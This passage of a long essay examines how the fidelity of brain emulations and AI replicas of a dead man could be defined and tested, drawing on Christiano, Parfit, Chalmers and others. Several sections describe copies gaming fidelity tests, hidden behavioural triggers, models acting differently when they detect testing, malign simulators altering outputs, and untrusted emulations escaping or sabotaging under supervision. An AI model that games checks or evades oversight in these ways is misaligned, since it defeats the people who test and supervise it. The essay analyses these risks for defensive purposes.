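Here V is the expected value of the result and ε is a small tolerance. To apply this, the AI has to know V, which includes knowing which changes in a person would matter to people and how much. That is a large part of what people don't know how to specify.

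Yudkowsky therefore looks for a notion of *faithful* that leaves V out. This standard would forbid the slight skew in serotonin that worries him, but also many changes that nobody would mind. A stricter standard can be simpler to state, just as it is easier to tell a house-sitter to leave everything where it was than to list every rearrangement that would annoy you. But the standard can't forbid all changes, because a simulation that included every quark would be far too slow. He hopes that the AI might need only a good model of what single neurons and synapses do, and no understanding of what the whole brain is for.

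Testing also has a moral limit. An AI could look for a good procedure by running millions of candidate brains for ten seconds each, but if the candidates were conscious, it would be creating millions of people and then killing them. *Computation Hazards* describes the general danger that a program might model people accurately enough for the models to suffer. To avoid this, Yudkowsky would prefer to check small pieces, up to perhaps two interacting columns of cortex, and infer from them that the whole brain would work.

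A shared bias is hardest to detect in small pieces. An error in one neuron might be no larger than the effect of a single phonon, the smallest unit of vibration in a material, which is well within the brain's thermal noise. Errors this small could still change the whole brain if they were all in the same direction. Yudkowsky leaves this problem open.

### A judge as capable as the builder

In a comment on the problem, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a standard based on behaviour rather than on values or neurons. An adequate model should be hard to distinguish from the original by how each responds to its inputs. To decide how hard, people would have two equally capable AIs compete, with one building the model and the other trying to tell the model's behaviour from the original's. Chaos doesn't prevent a model from meeting this standard, because the model doesn't have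 to give the same responses as the original. The second AI looks for responses that the original would have been unlikely to give.

This standard has a useful mathematical property. Suppose the judge sees a record of behaviour that is equally likely to come from the original or the copy, and even the best possible judge would be right only a fraction (1 + δ)/2 of the time. Then for any way of valuing those records,

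|V(original) − V(copy)| ≤ δ × (best value − worst value)

If the best possible judge would be right 51% of the time, δ is 0.02, and replacing the original with the copy makes the expected outcome worse by at most 2% of the gap between the best and worst outcomes. This limit applies without anyone having to say what they value. That is close to what Yudkowsky wanted, though 2% of the gap could still be a great deal if the worst outcome is terrible.

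The guarantee depends on the best *possible* judge, but people would have only the best judge they could build, and that judge could miss a real difference. For example, a copy might behave just like Coles unless a message contains one particular 20-digit number. A judge that tried a billion numbers a second would need about 1,600 years, on average, to find it. Christiano recognised that the proposal depends on whether the judge can learn to detect the differences that matter. He thought he would probably call this easy if the AI was powerful and the difference really important, but he expected Yudkowsky to call it far too hard to rely on.

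Christiano also considered giving the judge the model's intermediate results or simulated measurements of its brain, but doubted that this would help much. It might reveal some hidden faults, since a judge that could see which parts of the copy were active could notice one that never did anything. Even then, the judge would need something to compare the copy with. A living woman can answer new questions as long as she is willing, but the judge would soon run out of Coles's letters. And a judge that compares only behaviour could not reject a system like Block's table of conversations for having no mind.

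### A person as the shortest program

A few years earlier, Christiano had tried to specify a person without a judge at all. He wanted to define a goal for a powerful AI by reference to what a particular human would decide after long reflection, so he needed a mathematical expression that stood for that human. *Formalizing value extrapolation*, his 2012 announcement of the idea, and the discussion below it describe a definition with roughly these steps:

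1. Collect data, x, about the person's brain and behaviour.
2. Let H be the simplest program that reproduces x.
3. Put H in a hypothetical environment with an unlimited computer, and let it think for as long as it likes.
4. Take whatever H finally outputs as the value that the AI should maximise.

Step 2 is the part that specifies a copy. Infinitely many programs fit any finite set of data. One such program stores Coles's letters as a list and prints nonsense once the list runs out, but it has to contain every letter in full. A program that modelled the man who wrote them might be shorter, because the same memories and habits shaped thousands of his sentences. The *Solomonoff prior*, the usual way to formalize a preference for shorter programs, gives a program of L bits a weight proportional to 2^(−L), so a program ten bits shorter than another gets 1,024 times the weight.

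The definition has a meaning even if nobody runs H. Mathematicians can prove things about numbers too large to write down, and Christiano hoped that an AI could similarly work out what H would be likely to want. It might conclude, for example, that H would object to torture. Christiano did not think the plan would adequately solve the problem of controlling AI, but in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) he described it as the first precise specification he knew of for a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

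One commenter showed that a definition can be exact and still be useless to the AI. In the commenter's example, the definition replaces the brain data with a *cryptographic hash*, a short string computed from the data that in practice can't be turned back into it, and adds an instruction to search all possible data until one set matches. In principle the definition still picks out the same person, but the AI can learn nothing about that person from it. Christiano's essay had suggested that an AI unable to do this reasoning itself could borrow the models people already have of one another, or ask people directly. The commenter objected that the AI would need a usable model of a human before it could borrow anything, and didn't see how people could answer its questions when they can't formally define a word like "torture".

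Builders who used a more practical model would have to simplify it, and *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) objects that each simplification hides a choice about values. Hunger makes people less charitable and less clear-headed, which is a reason to leave it out. But being able to go hungry may be part of why people care about others who do. The choice is easier for someone who wants a copy of Coles rather than a moral adviser, because Coles got hungry and his copy should too. The builders would still face a difficult choice about how often to feed the copy.

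An accurate H might also change in step 3. Christiano pointed out that a person with an infinitely powerful computer would realise they were in a hypothetical situation, and said that his own views about the moral importance of hypothetical people would change if this happened to him. Other commenters expected boredom, resentment or endless distraction. A specification can therefore pick out the right person but put them in conditions that change the answers they give.

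### Programs that contain the person, or someone else

The simplest program that fits the data might not be a model of the person. In *Hazards for formal specifications* (2011), Christiano warned that if the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the best description of a human's behaviour may be little more than a description of the universe. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* illustrates this with someone typing. One program could print the right text by simulating the typist and the room, another by simulating the whole Earth, and a third by simulating the whole universe from the beginning.

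The universe might well be the shortest, because the prior ignores how long a program takes to run. A model of Coles alone must list the details of his brain, and his wiring might take petabytes. A program for the universe needs only

L(laws) + L(starting conditions) + L(pointer to Coles's output)

The laws of physics and the starting conditions may be short to describe. Locating one cubic centimetre of the observable universe takes only about 290 bits, but the program must also specify when to look and how to turn moving atoms into letters, which Xu thinks would be complicated. The argument is weaker if physics is truly random, because the program would then have to store the chance events that made Coles who he was.

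A program of this kind would get every letter right, because Coles is in it. But no separate part of the program is Coles, so nobody could extract him and ask him something new. Running the program forward would show a universe in which he died in December 2014.

The other hazard is that the program might describe another agent that is producing the data. A civilisation in another universe, with far more computing power than ours, might simulate Coles. If that universe has simpler laws than ours, a program that runs it and reads off the simulation of Coles could be shorter still. The simulators could then reproduce all the known letters correctly and change the next one to suit themselves. An AI that relied on the shortest program would accept the altered letter as what Coles would have written.

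Xu argues that a program that behaves correctly and then cheats need not be longer than one that only behaves correctly, because nobody has to write the cheating into it. The program contains simple laws that give rise to agents, and the agents decide to cheat. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, by a former sceptic, makes a similar point using two planets with the same physics. A program for the real planet and one for a simulation of it each need the laws, some starting conditions and a pointer. The simulators' technology adds nothing to the length because it develops as the program runs.

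*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument?* raises a better objection. Nobody can compute the Solomonoff prior, including agents inside the programs, so it is unclear how they could look for places where others are using it. A real AI would use some approximation, and the simulators would have to guess which. A penalty for slow programs would help, though a mild one might not be enough. If simulating the universe took 10¹²⁰ steps, a penalty of one bit per doubling of running time would add only about 400 bits. A strict time limit would rule such programs out, but the shortest program left might be a quick imitation of Coles's style.

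A more ordinary version of the second hazard already affects replicas. If an assistant drafted half of Coles's later letters and he only signed them, the best model of those letters would be partly a model of the assistant. People who let a language model write their emails create the same problem for anyone who builds a replica from their archive. The replica could pass a comparison with the archive because the archive contains the same misattributed writing.

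### Whether small errors ruin a mind

Some critics of Christiano's plan argued that human minds are too fragile to specify in this way. A dose of LSD can convince someone that the world is about to end, and damage to part of the frontal lobes can change a person's moral judgements. If such small physical changes can alter what people value, a program that is slightly wrong about a brain might describe someone with very different values. On this view, teaching an AI good values directly could be easier than describing a person who has them.

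Defenders of the plan replied that fragility makes a person easier to specify. A small error that greatly changes the model's behaviour will soon produce wrong predictions, so the data will rule it out. The errors that remain should make little difference. Flipping random bits in a computer's memory will probably crash it, but that doesn't make a working computer hard to describe. One critic claimed that slight magnetic tampering with the amygdala (a region involved in fear and aggression) could produce a would-be murderer. This was disputed and had little evidence behind it, although magnetic stimulation can make a finger twitch or briefly stop someone speaking.

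The defenders are right about errors whose effects appear in the data. Their reply fails in the case of the woman who gave to charity, because a model that was wrong about her motives correctly predicted ten years of gifts. A builder would therefore want data from unusual conditions, such as how the person behaved when exhausted, bereaved or unobserved. The defenders' fallback was to use the model of a person only to identify whom the AI should ask, so a rough description would be good enough. That works for an AI that needs guidance from living people, but not for someone who wants the copy because the original is gone.

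### What a pass is worth

However people define fidelity, they will probably end up testing candidates and keeping one that passes. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 candidate emulations of Coles, and 1% of them are faithful. The test passes 95% of the faithful candidates and 5% of the others, so 95 of the 100 faithful ones pass, along with 495 of the 9,900 unfaithful ones. The chance that a copy which passed is faithful is

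95 / (95 + 495) ≈ 16%

The test is informative because a pass raises the chance that a copy is faithful from 1% to about one in six, but most copies that pass are still unfaithful. This result depends heavily on the share of candidates that were faithful before testing, which nobody knows. If half had been faithful, a pass would have raised the chance to 95%.

This can mislead people even if the builder is honest. If the builder makes candidates one at a time until one passes, it will make about 17 on average. Coles's friends would meet only the last one and be told that it passed a test that 95% of bad copies fail. Even a builder that never makes a faithful copy would produce a copy that passes after about 20 attempts.

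A second test helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent, passing both tests would raise the chance that the copy is faithful to about 78%. If the unfaithful copies that passed the first test also passed the second for the same reason, the second would add nothing.

A builder that *optimises* for the test, by changing its candidates in response to their results, is a bigger problem. Suppose the friends ask about thirty shared memories and a candidate gets four wrong. The cheapest repair is to insert those four memories. The candidate now passes, and the rest of its memory is as bad as before. Repairs like this raise the pass rate of unfaithful copies without making them faithful. If 1% of the candidates are still faithful, the value of a pass falls quickly:

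| Unfaithful copies that pass | Chance that a copy which passed is faithful |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91% |
| 1% | 49% |
| 5% | 16% |
| 20% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 1.9% |
| 95% | 1.0% |

In the last row, the test no longer provides any information. Optimising can also produce more faithful copies, which the table leaves out. If the builder's work raised the faithful share to 20% and the unfaithful pass rate to 50%, a copy that passed would be faithful 32% of the time, twice the original figure. The effect of optimising therefore depends on whether the easiest way to raise a copy's score is to make it more like Coles. Google DeepMind (2020) similarly warned that when a reward function is even slightly wrong, a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate solution quite different from the intended one.

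*Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* describes an extreme case of this, in which an AI shows people possible future worlds and they inspect each one using a limited set of checks. A world that the AI has optimised to pass those checks could seem wonderful wherever they look but be full of suffering everywhere else. Similarly, a widow might question a copy of her husband about every doubt she had and grow more confident with each answer. If the builder had trained the copy on what reassures widows, her confidence would be poor evidence that it was like him.

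A copy might also behave well only during the test. Researchers have found that current AI models can sometimes recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently when they do. A replica built on such a model could inherit this ability. A faithful emulation of Coles would have it too, because Coles himself would have noticed if his friends had started quizzing him about old conferences.

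### Keeping the test out of the builder's hands

The simplest protection is to keep some questions secret. Coles's family could seal a box of letters before the builder started work and compare the copy's replies with them at the end. The builder must not find the same letters elsewhere, such as among the recipients' papers, or learn much from its test results. If a test has 420 yes-or-no questions and the builder is told its total score after each attempt, it can change one answer at a time and work out every correct answer within 421 attempts. Even if it is told only "pass" or "fail", if 20 unfaithful copies each have an independent 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. Each set of questions should therefore be used only once, so the supply of letters from a dead man will soon run out.

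Independent builders are useful because their copies can be compared on questions to which nobody knows the answer. If two copies disagree about whether Coles would have given up the last of his brain tissue, at least one is wrong, and his executor knows to be careful. Agreement is less conclusive because both copies could be making the same mistake. Suppose each copy gets 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their mistakes are independent, they agree 82% of the time, and only 1.2% of the answers they agree on are wrong. If both builders used the same language model and the copies make identical mistakes, they always agree and are still wrong 10% of the time. Using two different companies may therefore not be enough to make the copies' mistakes independent.

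A record of how the builder made the copy would show what data went in, whether the data included any test questions, and how many candidates failed before this one passed. A pass after 400 failures deserves less trust than a pass on the first attempt. The builder could falsify its record, so a separate party should keep it. Publishing a hash of each entry when it is written would let anyone detect later changes, but it wouldn't show that the original entry was true.

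Inspecting the copy's internals can reveal faults that conversation would miss. If the copy's code compares each message with a 20-digit number, someone reading the code could find that check in an afternoon, while the judge in Christiano's game might never find it. In a neural network, the same trigger could be spread over millions of weights. Probes like the ones Wu and Shi used can detect some of what a model represents, but they need good labelled examples. Inspection also loses its value if the builder trains against it, because the builder may learn to hide a fault instead of removing it, so it makes sense to keep at least one kind of inspection hidden from the builder.

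The best reference for checking a copy is the living original, who can face the same new problem on the same day, before either has heard the other's answer. This comparison would catch a replica that had learned only the archive. It isn't possible for an emulation made by slicing up the brain, unless the original answers questions beforehand and the builder never sees the questions or answers. Builders could also test their method on living volunteers, which would be easy for a replica company, and use it for the dead only if it worked. That would show whether the method works in general, but it might still fail for a particular copy.

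None of these checks would make people certain enough of a copy's fidelity for every purpose, so they can also limit what it is allowed to do. If a copy of Coles could spend $500 a month and was reviewed after six months, it could waste at most $3,000 of his estate before the review, whatever its values were. Limits don't make the copy more faithful, and they work less well against persuasion, since a copy with no legal powers could still talk his family into something. A copy that wanted more power might also behave perfectly until the review, so the limits should depend on how much damage a mistake could do as well as on how well the copy has behaved.

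### Using bad emulations to build better ones

The first useful emulations may not be faithful. Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, suggests that they might resemble brain-damaged amnesiacs whom developers had gradually altered, often in novel ways, to work better. They could be productive without being stable or humane. A company or state that waited for better emulations would risk losing a huge competitive advantage, and the longer the wait, the more likely it is that somebody would widely deploy unstable or inhumane ones.

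Shulman asks whether the untrustworthy emulations could shorten the wait by helping with the research. Trustworthy emulations running on hardware a hundred times faster could do a human team's work up to a hundred times faster. Untrustworthy ones would need human supervisors to stop them from escaping or sabotaging the project, and the supervisors would work at ordinary speed. If a fraction h of the work has to wait for humans and the rest runs 100 times faster, the overall speedup is

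1 / (h + (1 − h)/100)

The work goes about nine times faster when humans must do a tenth of it, and about fifty times faster when they do a hundredth. Shulman argues that the gain could be large even with supervision.

The plan works best on tasks whose results are easier for people to check than to produce. If an emulation traced neurons through a scan, people could retrace a random sample. If it proposed a faster microscope, they could build and test it. But the plan depends on deciding whether a new emulation has its original's values, which is much harder to check. An untrustworthy emulation could also bias that decision in a way that looked like an honest choice of parameters. Supervisors could reduce the risk by giving untrusted emulations only pieces of the work and running the fidelity tests themselves. They would still face an ethical question, because a damaged mind that works for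 its makers under guard may be a person.

### Whether an emulation would be easier to trust

Much of the interest in emulation among people worried about AI comes from the hope that a copy of a decent person would be safer than an AI built from scratch. Workshop participants who discussed this years ago reportedly all wished that uploads could come first. They worried that the neuroscience needed for uploads would first produce brain-like AIs without a human upbringing or human emotions.

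Sceptics writing in 2026 think uploading could easily produce someone who is "effectively drunk or insane". They argue that a brain's moment-to-moment activity is fairly robust, since patients who lose a good deal of tissue can often still think and speak. But the rules by which its connections change over hours and days seem much more delicate. Antidepressants alter how people process emotions, benzodiazepines impair memory formation, and lack of sleep disrupts memory consolidation. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might therefore start as a good likeness and drift, much as a person might after long use of a drug.

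If this is right, tests on the first day would miss the fault because it would not yet be present. The sceptics estimate that running one emulation would cost about $40,000 an hour, so observing it continuously for two weeks would cost around $13 million. Testing 17 candidates to get one pass would cost well over $200 million, and two weeks may not be long enough for the fault to appear.

The sceptics also argue that people can see much more of the inner workings of a language model than of an emulation, and will have put far more effort into designing, aligning and testing it. They doubt that even a perfect copy of a good person would stay trustworthy in circumstances as strange as an emulation's. A commenter on *A world of competing human emulations* similarly could easily imagine their values changing over hundreds of years until they became someone they would now find horrifying.

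Those who favour emulation reply that a faithful copy starts with something close to human values, which an AI does not have by default. If people have known the original for forty years, they also have evidence of how that person behaves under pressure, which they don't have for any new AI. But this evidence applies to the copy only as far as the copy is faithful, and testing may leave that at 16%. AI's advantage in being easier to inspect is also smaller than it sounds, because the makers of an emulation can read the state of every simulated neuron, pause the emulation and run it again. With both kinds of system, the makers can read the internal values but struggle to interpret them.

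The drift might be avoidable. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* allows that an emulation of the brain's electrical activity alone, without learning, might be useful and fairly easy to make. Its makers could restart it from the same state each morning, so it would have no time to drift. It might be a reasonable adviser for an hour, but it could not remember talking to Coles's friends the day before.

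## Whether enough fidelity makes the copy the same person

An emulation of Coles that passed every possible test would be *qualitatively* identical to him, meaning exactly alike, but it might still not be *numerically* identical to him, meaning one and the same. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, explains the difference with billiard balls. Two white balls can be exactly alike and still be two balls, and if somebody paints one of them red, it is still the same ball. Likeness is therefore neither enough nor necessary for a billiard ball's identity. Philosophers disagree about whether the same is true of people and, if it isn't, about how much likeness identity requires.

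### From Napoleon to Greta Garbo

Parfit starts from direct psychological connections, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention or still holding a belief. Someone today might have several thousand such connections with someone yesterday, or only one. Parfit says nobody can plausibly define exactly how many are enough. He claims only that it is enough to have at least half the number that hold over a day in nearly every actual person's life, and he calls this *strong* connectedness. A man of 70 may remember hardly anything of any particular day when he was 20, but an overlapping chain of strongly connected days links him to his younger self. Parfit calls this chain *psychological continuity*.

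He then imagines a surgeon with many switches, each of which replaces a few of a patient's memories with Napoleon's or changes his character slightly. The first two switches make the patient more bad-tempered and stop him from being upset by seeing people killed. If the surgeon flips every switch, the person who wakes up is wholly like Napoleon and remembers nothing of the patient's life. This range of cases is the *Psychological Spectrum*. No single switch seems enough to end the patient's existence, which suggests that he would survive them all. Many people would accept this conclusion because his brain is still there.

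The *Combined Spectrum* rules out that answer. The surgeons now replace the patient's cells too, and the new cells come with the memories, traits and looks of Greta Garbo at the age of 30. The cases range from doing nothing to destroying the patient and building a replica of Garbo out of new matter, who is clearly not him. So either there is a sharp line somewhere between these extremes, or in some cases there is no answer to whether he survives.

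Parfit finds the sharp line very hard to believe, because it would mean that a few cells and one small trait could make the difference between life and death, and that nobody could ever discover which ones. Performing the operations wouldn't reveal them. At some point the person waking up would stop claiming to be the patient, but in such a case people's beliefs about who they are prove nothing. He concludes that identity can be indeterminate, and compares this to a club that stops meeting and starts again years later with some of the same members, the same name and the same rules. Someone who knows all of that can still ask whether it is the same club, even though there may be nothing more to find out.

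Replicas form a similar spectrum. At the far end is the typical retired scientist a language model would produce if it knew nothing about Coles, and each letter in the archive moves the replica a little closer to Coles. If Parfit is right, no particular score marks the point where the replica becomes Coles. People could say only which connections it has with Coles and how many. In Parfit's view, those connections are what matters in survival, and they come in degrees.

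### A line that nobody can find

Parfit accepts that a hidden line is coherent. Some philosophers think even heaps have one, so that some exact number of grains makes the smallest heap, although nobody can know the number. They would say the spectrum shows only that we don't know where the line is.

People have an extra reason to want a definite answer about themselves. Teaching notes for Pomona College's *Problems of Philosophy Fall 2023* present it as an argument. Suppose a person wakes up after one of these operations and sees a white room. If it were indeterminate whether that person is me, it would be indeterminate whether I see the room. But it seems that I must either see it or not, so my identity can't be indeterminate. Parfit admits that most people think this way, but he thinks they are mistaken. In his view, they picture themselves as something separate from their brains, bodies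 and experiences, and that separate thing would have to end up either in the room or outside it.

Students in a Pomona College class raised problems for both sides. One pointed out that most people change so much between infancy and old age that they would cross almost any sharp line. Another replied that real changes are gradual while the surgeon's are sudden, which may be why the examples mislead. A third noted that if some cases are indeterminate, the border between them and the clear cases must be indeterminate too, which is hard to understand.

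Whether there is a hidden line between surviving and dying might make little difference to someone deciding whether to be copied. Suppose a woman's copy would keep 90% of her psychological connections. If there is a line, and she thinks it equally likely to fall anywhere from 0% to 100%, she has a 90% chance of surviving and a 10% chance of dying. If there is no line, she is certain to keep most of what matters, perhaps about 90% of it. The expected values are similar, but a woman who hates risking her life would have more reason to refuse if there is a line.

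### Rebuilding Einstein

Parfit's surgeons know the state of every cell, but Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, considers people who have left only records. In *reconstructive uploading*, a superintelligent AI would rebuild someone from whatever remained, such as brain scans, genetic material, recordings, writings and other people's testimony. He thinks this might be possible because all human brains have a similar structure, so even limited information could rule out many possibilities. With detailed brain images and extensive video, the AI might get close to a *functional isomorph*, in which a computational element does exactly what each neuron did. If it did this for Einstein, an optimist would say that he had woken from a long coma, while a pessimist would say that at best a copy of him had survived.

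Chalmers believes that an isomorph, a system with the same organisation as the original, would be conscious in the same way, but he denies that having the same organisation is enough to make them the same person. He imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin has the same organisation and the same conscious states, but if somebody killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would be dead.

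He gives one argument for each side. In the pessimistic argument, technicians scan a man called Dave without harming him and run the upload, DigiDave.

1. DigiDave is not Dave, because Dave is still there in his own body.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave when the body survives, he is not Dave when the scan destroys it.
3. So destructive uploading does not preserve Dave.

In the optimistic argument, surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with silicon that does the same job. It is hard to believe that any one operation kills him, so he still seems to be alive after a hundred months, when nothing biological is left. Replacing the neurons over hours, over minutes or all at once doesn't seem different in principle, so instant destructive uploading also preserves him.

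The two arguments can't both be sound. An optimist can reject the second premise of the first by saying that a person survives as whatever later thing is most closely related to them. Whether DigiDave is Dave would then depend on what happened to Dave's original body. Chalmers thinks the optimist's best reply is that Dave survives as both the original and DigiDave, as in a case where someone divides, without being identical to either. The pessimist's best reply to the second argument is that the intermediate stages matter. A ship whose planks are replaced one by one is plausibly the same ship, while a duplicate built from scratch is arguably a new one. Chalmers leans towards optimism, but he would hesitate before having his own brain destroyed and is reasonably confident only that people would survive gradual uploading.

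Both arguments assume a perfect copy, so they don't help settle how many faults a copy can have and still be the same person. Chalmers thinks that people's views of reconstruction will mostly follow their views of ordinary uploading, which seems right if the AI really recovers an isomorph of the original brain. Letters would not be enough for that, because many different brains could have produced the same ones. Two AIs working from the same letters might therefore build replicas with different memories and equally good claims to be the person who wrote them.

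A preserved brain like Coles's could be uploaded more than once. Chalmers imagines people making a series of better and better uploads from a preserved brain, then finally reactivating the brain itself. An optimist might say that the person survived in all of them, while a pessimist might say that only the reactivated brain was that person. Chalmers points out that people who arrange to have their brains preserved might want to leave instructions that reflect their view.

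Philosophers are divided on these questions. Chalmers reports a 2009 survey that asked 931 philosophers about teletransportation, in which a machine destroys a person's body and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. Of these, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the person would survive, and 31% towards the view that the person would die. Among those who favoured a psychological account of identity, 67% chose survival and 22% death, compared with 12% and 70% among those who favoured a biological account. The question assumed a perfect copy, so better measurements would not have changed their answers.

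### Patterns, ghosts and griefbots

Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, avoids choosing between these camps by distinguishing *types* from *tokens*. If the word "the" occurs twenty times on a page, there are twenty tokens of one type. Shakespeare's manuscript of *Hamlet* is lost, but the play survives because later copies are tokens of the same type. Walker thinks the distinction also applies to people, so that uploading destroys the token, a particular body, but preserves the type. Two emulations from one scan would both be tokens of the type Coles, so nobody would have to decide which one was really him.

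To show that the type can matter more than the token, Walker imagines aliens who warn you that within twelve hours a massive stroke will wipe out many of your memories and impair your intelligence. They can't prevent it, but they can make an exact replica of you with healthy arteries, on the condition that only one of the two bodies survives. Most people Walker asked preferred the replica. The choice is meant to be purely selfish, and you would rather live on after the stroke than die, so he thinks that anyone who picks the replica must expect to survive as it. That may not follow, because people can find it hard to set aside their families and unfinished work when they imagine such a choice. Most of them also said they would not use a teletransporter to avoid a three-week journey, which Walker attributes to reluctance to give up the token for so little.

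Walker assumes the scan captures everything, so he doesn't say how much error a type can tolerate. An edition of *Hamlet* with a misprint is still *Hamlet*. If an editor rewrote it one line at a time, nobody could say which line turned it into a different play, and the same difficulty arises for a copy of Coles.

In *Survival as a Digital Ghost*, Steinhart (2007) doesn't need a threshold of fidelity, because he thinks people already survive a little in their diaries, photographs and recordings. A *digital ghost* combines a "diary", a database of everything recorded about someone's life, with an "animator", a program that uses the diary to try to reconstruct what it was like to be them. A coarse diary might record only a heart rate, while the finest would describe every cell down to its molecules. The simplest animator answers questions from the diary, and the most powerful simulates the whole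 body and brain.

Steinhart imagines a visitor setting the ghost to any day of the person's life. The ghost should then have forgotten whatever the person had forgotten by that day, even if the diary records it.

Something of Coles plausibly survives in a photograph, but he could hardly have cared about the photograph's future as his own, which the roadmap's personal identity level requires. If a photograph counts as a small degree of survival, people still have to say how much survival is worth wanting.

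*Digital survival with griefbots* (Gan, 2026) also treats survival as a matter of degree but measures it by other people's attitudes. On this account, a griefbot, or replica of a dead person, lets him survive to the extent that it preserves his relationships and people keep track of him through it. Coles could survive for a friend who wrote to the replica every week but not for a colleague who ignored it. This fits how some mourners behave, but it weakens the link between survival and fidelity, since a company could increase a customer's survival by making the replica more appealing to his family.

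### When no score is enough

Others think that no degree of likeness could make a copy the same person. In *Could an AI Be Immortal*, the philosopher Susan Schneider allows that the android Data from *Star Trek* might last for billions of years if he avoided accidents, but not by having his program moved from one physical object to another. *Mind uploading* (Pigliucci 2014) also disputes Chalmers's claims for uploading. The New Atlantis reports a related argument by the philosopher Patrick Hopkins, himself a transhumanist. He argues that people who hope to transfer their minds treat the mind as separate from the body, although most of them say they are materialists.

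That criticism works against anyone who thinks something travels from the brain to the computer, but not against Parfit, who requires only that certain relations hold between the earlier and later person, such as the later one remembering what happened to the earlier one.

On the physical view that Parfit describes, a person survives if enough of their brain continues to exist as the brain of a living person, without branching. Coles would not survive as a perfect emulation on this view. He would survive if doctors could revive his preserved brain, even if he woke with no memories. Physical views still need a threshold for how much of the brain is enough. Parfit imagines surgeons replacing 1%, 50% or 99% of a patient's cells with exact duplicates. Every patient would wake up feeling the same and claiming to be the same person, so asking them couldn't reveal a critical percentage.

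### What the wiring leaves out

Mandelbaum (2022) argues in *Everything and More* that a copy of someone's neural wiring might not have a mind like theirs. The wiring diagram, or connectome, leaves out hormones and neuromodulators, which can switch a whole circuit on or off and make a steadily firing neuron fire in bursts. In the worm *C. elegans*, they act on every neuron and synapse. Drugs can make people sleepy, calm or excited, probably without changing the connectome at all. So a copy of the wiring could be a listless version of an energetic person, and Mandelbaum doubts that it would be the same individual.

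He leaves defenders of emulation with two options. They can say that the mind depends on functions below the level of the neuron, which means an emulation needs far more data. Or they can accept the biological theory of consciousness, on which consciousness requires the brain's own machinery, so a digital emulation would probably have no experiences. He argues only that the biological theory is a serious possibility. Two of its main rivals would allow a digital mind, because they explain consciousness by what a mental state does. On one theory, a state is conscious when the person has a thought about it. On the other, it is conscious when it is available to many of the mind's processes at once.

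Mandelbaum adds that wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so an emulation without feelings might have no motives and do nothing. If he is right, the lack of feelings would at least be easy to notice.

His argument is strong against a copy of the wiring alone, but many researchers already expect an emulation to include some chemistry. It is less clear how the argument bears on identity. A woman on sedatives is calmer than usual but still herself. A copy of her that could only be calm would be a more serious problem, because it would lack her range of moods.

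### A year's worth of difference

Even without settling what a person is, we could use ordinary change to decide how much a copy may differ from the original. People change over a year, and nobody thinks this kills them. So a copy might count as the same person if it differs from the original by no more than the original would change in a year.

Psychologists have measured how much people change. In 2000 Brent Roberts and Wendy DelVecchio combined 152 studies that had tested people's personality traits more than once. Over an interval of about seven years, people's earlier and later scores had a correlation of 0.54 in their college years, 0.64 at around 30, and 0.74 between 50 and 70. If r is the correlation and average scores stay the same, the typical difference between two scores, in standard deviations, is

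√(2(1 − r))

Among people of 50 to 70, the typical (root-mean-square) difference between someone's scores on a trait seven years apart is 0.72 standard deviations. For two strangers, whose scores don't correlate, it is 1.41. So on a typical trait, a man of 60 differs from himself seven years ago about half as much as from a stranger. Some of this difference is error in the questionnaires, since people's answers vary even over two weeks, but a copy's score would contain similar errors.

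Over one year the correlation should be higher, say 0.85. Then 95% of the time, the original's score on a trait would be within about 1.07 standard deviations of where it was a year earlier. If testers apply that limit to five independent traits and scores follow a bell curve, the original would pass about 77% of the time after a year. About one stranger in twenty would pass too, so in a world of eight billion people, about 400 million could count as Coles.

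The standard is also more lenient for people who change more. Over seven years, the typical difference is 0.96 standard deviations for a student and 0.72 for a 60-year-old, so the standard would allow a worse copy of the student. It also limits how much a copy can differ from the person, but not which traits or views can differ. Coles changed his mind about cryonics, and a copy that went back to his old view would differ from him no more than his earlier self did. A copy that differed by the same amount in honesty might be much harder for his friends to accept.

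The standard can reject the original person even when it accepts someone else. The stroke victim in Walker's example would fail it because his memory and intelligence would have changed by far more than an ordinary year allows. But he would still be in the same hospital bed and still married to his wife, and most people would say that he had survived, even if they would rather have been the replica.

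Being within a year's difference also can't define identity, because it doesn't carry over along a chain of copies. If A is the same person as B, and B is the same person as C, then A must be the same person as C. But someone could make a copy of Coles, then a copy of that copy, and so on, each within a year's difference of the last, and eventually arrive at Greta Garbo. Parfit makes the same point about strong connectedness, so he relies on chains of it instead.

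### Where the likeness comes from

Testing particular memories would exclude most of the 400 million, since very few strangers could say what Coles argued about at a certain conference. But a correct answer doesn't always come from memory. Someone who had studied his letters could also give it, and so could a replica.

Parfit illustrates this with a climber who falls and is knocked unconscious. A companion later tells him what he shouted just before the fall. Years afterwards, the climber seems to remember hearing the shout. This apparent memory is accurate, but he has it only because his companion told him, since people never remember the last moments before such a blow. If a builder fixes a faulty emulation by inserting four memories that Coles's friends described, the emulation is in the same position as the climber.

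Parfit distinguishes three versions of the psychological view, which differ in what they allow to cause psychological continuity. The narrow version requires the normal cause, which for memory includes the survival of the brain, so it rules out every digital copy. The wide version accepts any reliable cause. An accurate scan would qualify, because if Coles's memories had been different, the emulation's would have been too. The widest version accepts any cause.

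Replicas only partly satisfy the wide version. If Coles described a conference in a letter, the replica's knowledge of it depends fairly reliably on him. But if the replica just guesses the most common name for his childhood pet, it would have given the same answer whatever the pet was called, so even a correct guess would not depend on him. Testers could check for this dependence by removing or altering the relevant letters and seeing whether the answer changed.

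Parfit doesn't think we need to choose among the three versions. He compares an abnormal cause to an artificial eye, which might not let a blind person "see" in the strict sense but would give them something just as good. Parfit (1993) later conceded that one of his main arguments, about a person who divides in two, doesn't support this view, because someone could accept that argument and still believe it matters greatly whether psychological continuity has its normal cause. Koene writes that whole brain emulation assumes "psychological causal continuity" can be maintained, so he too requires more than a good match.

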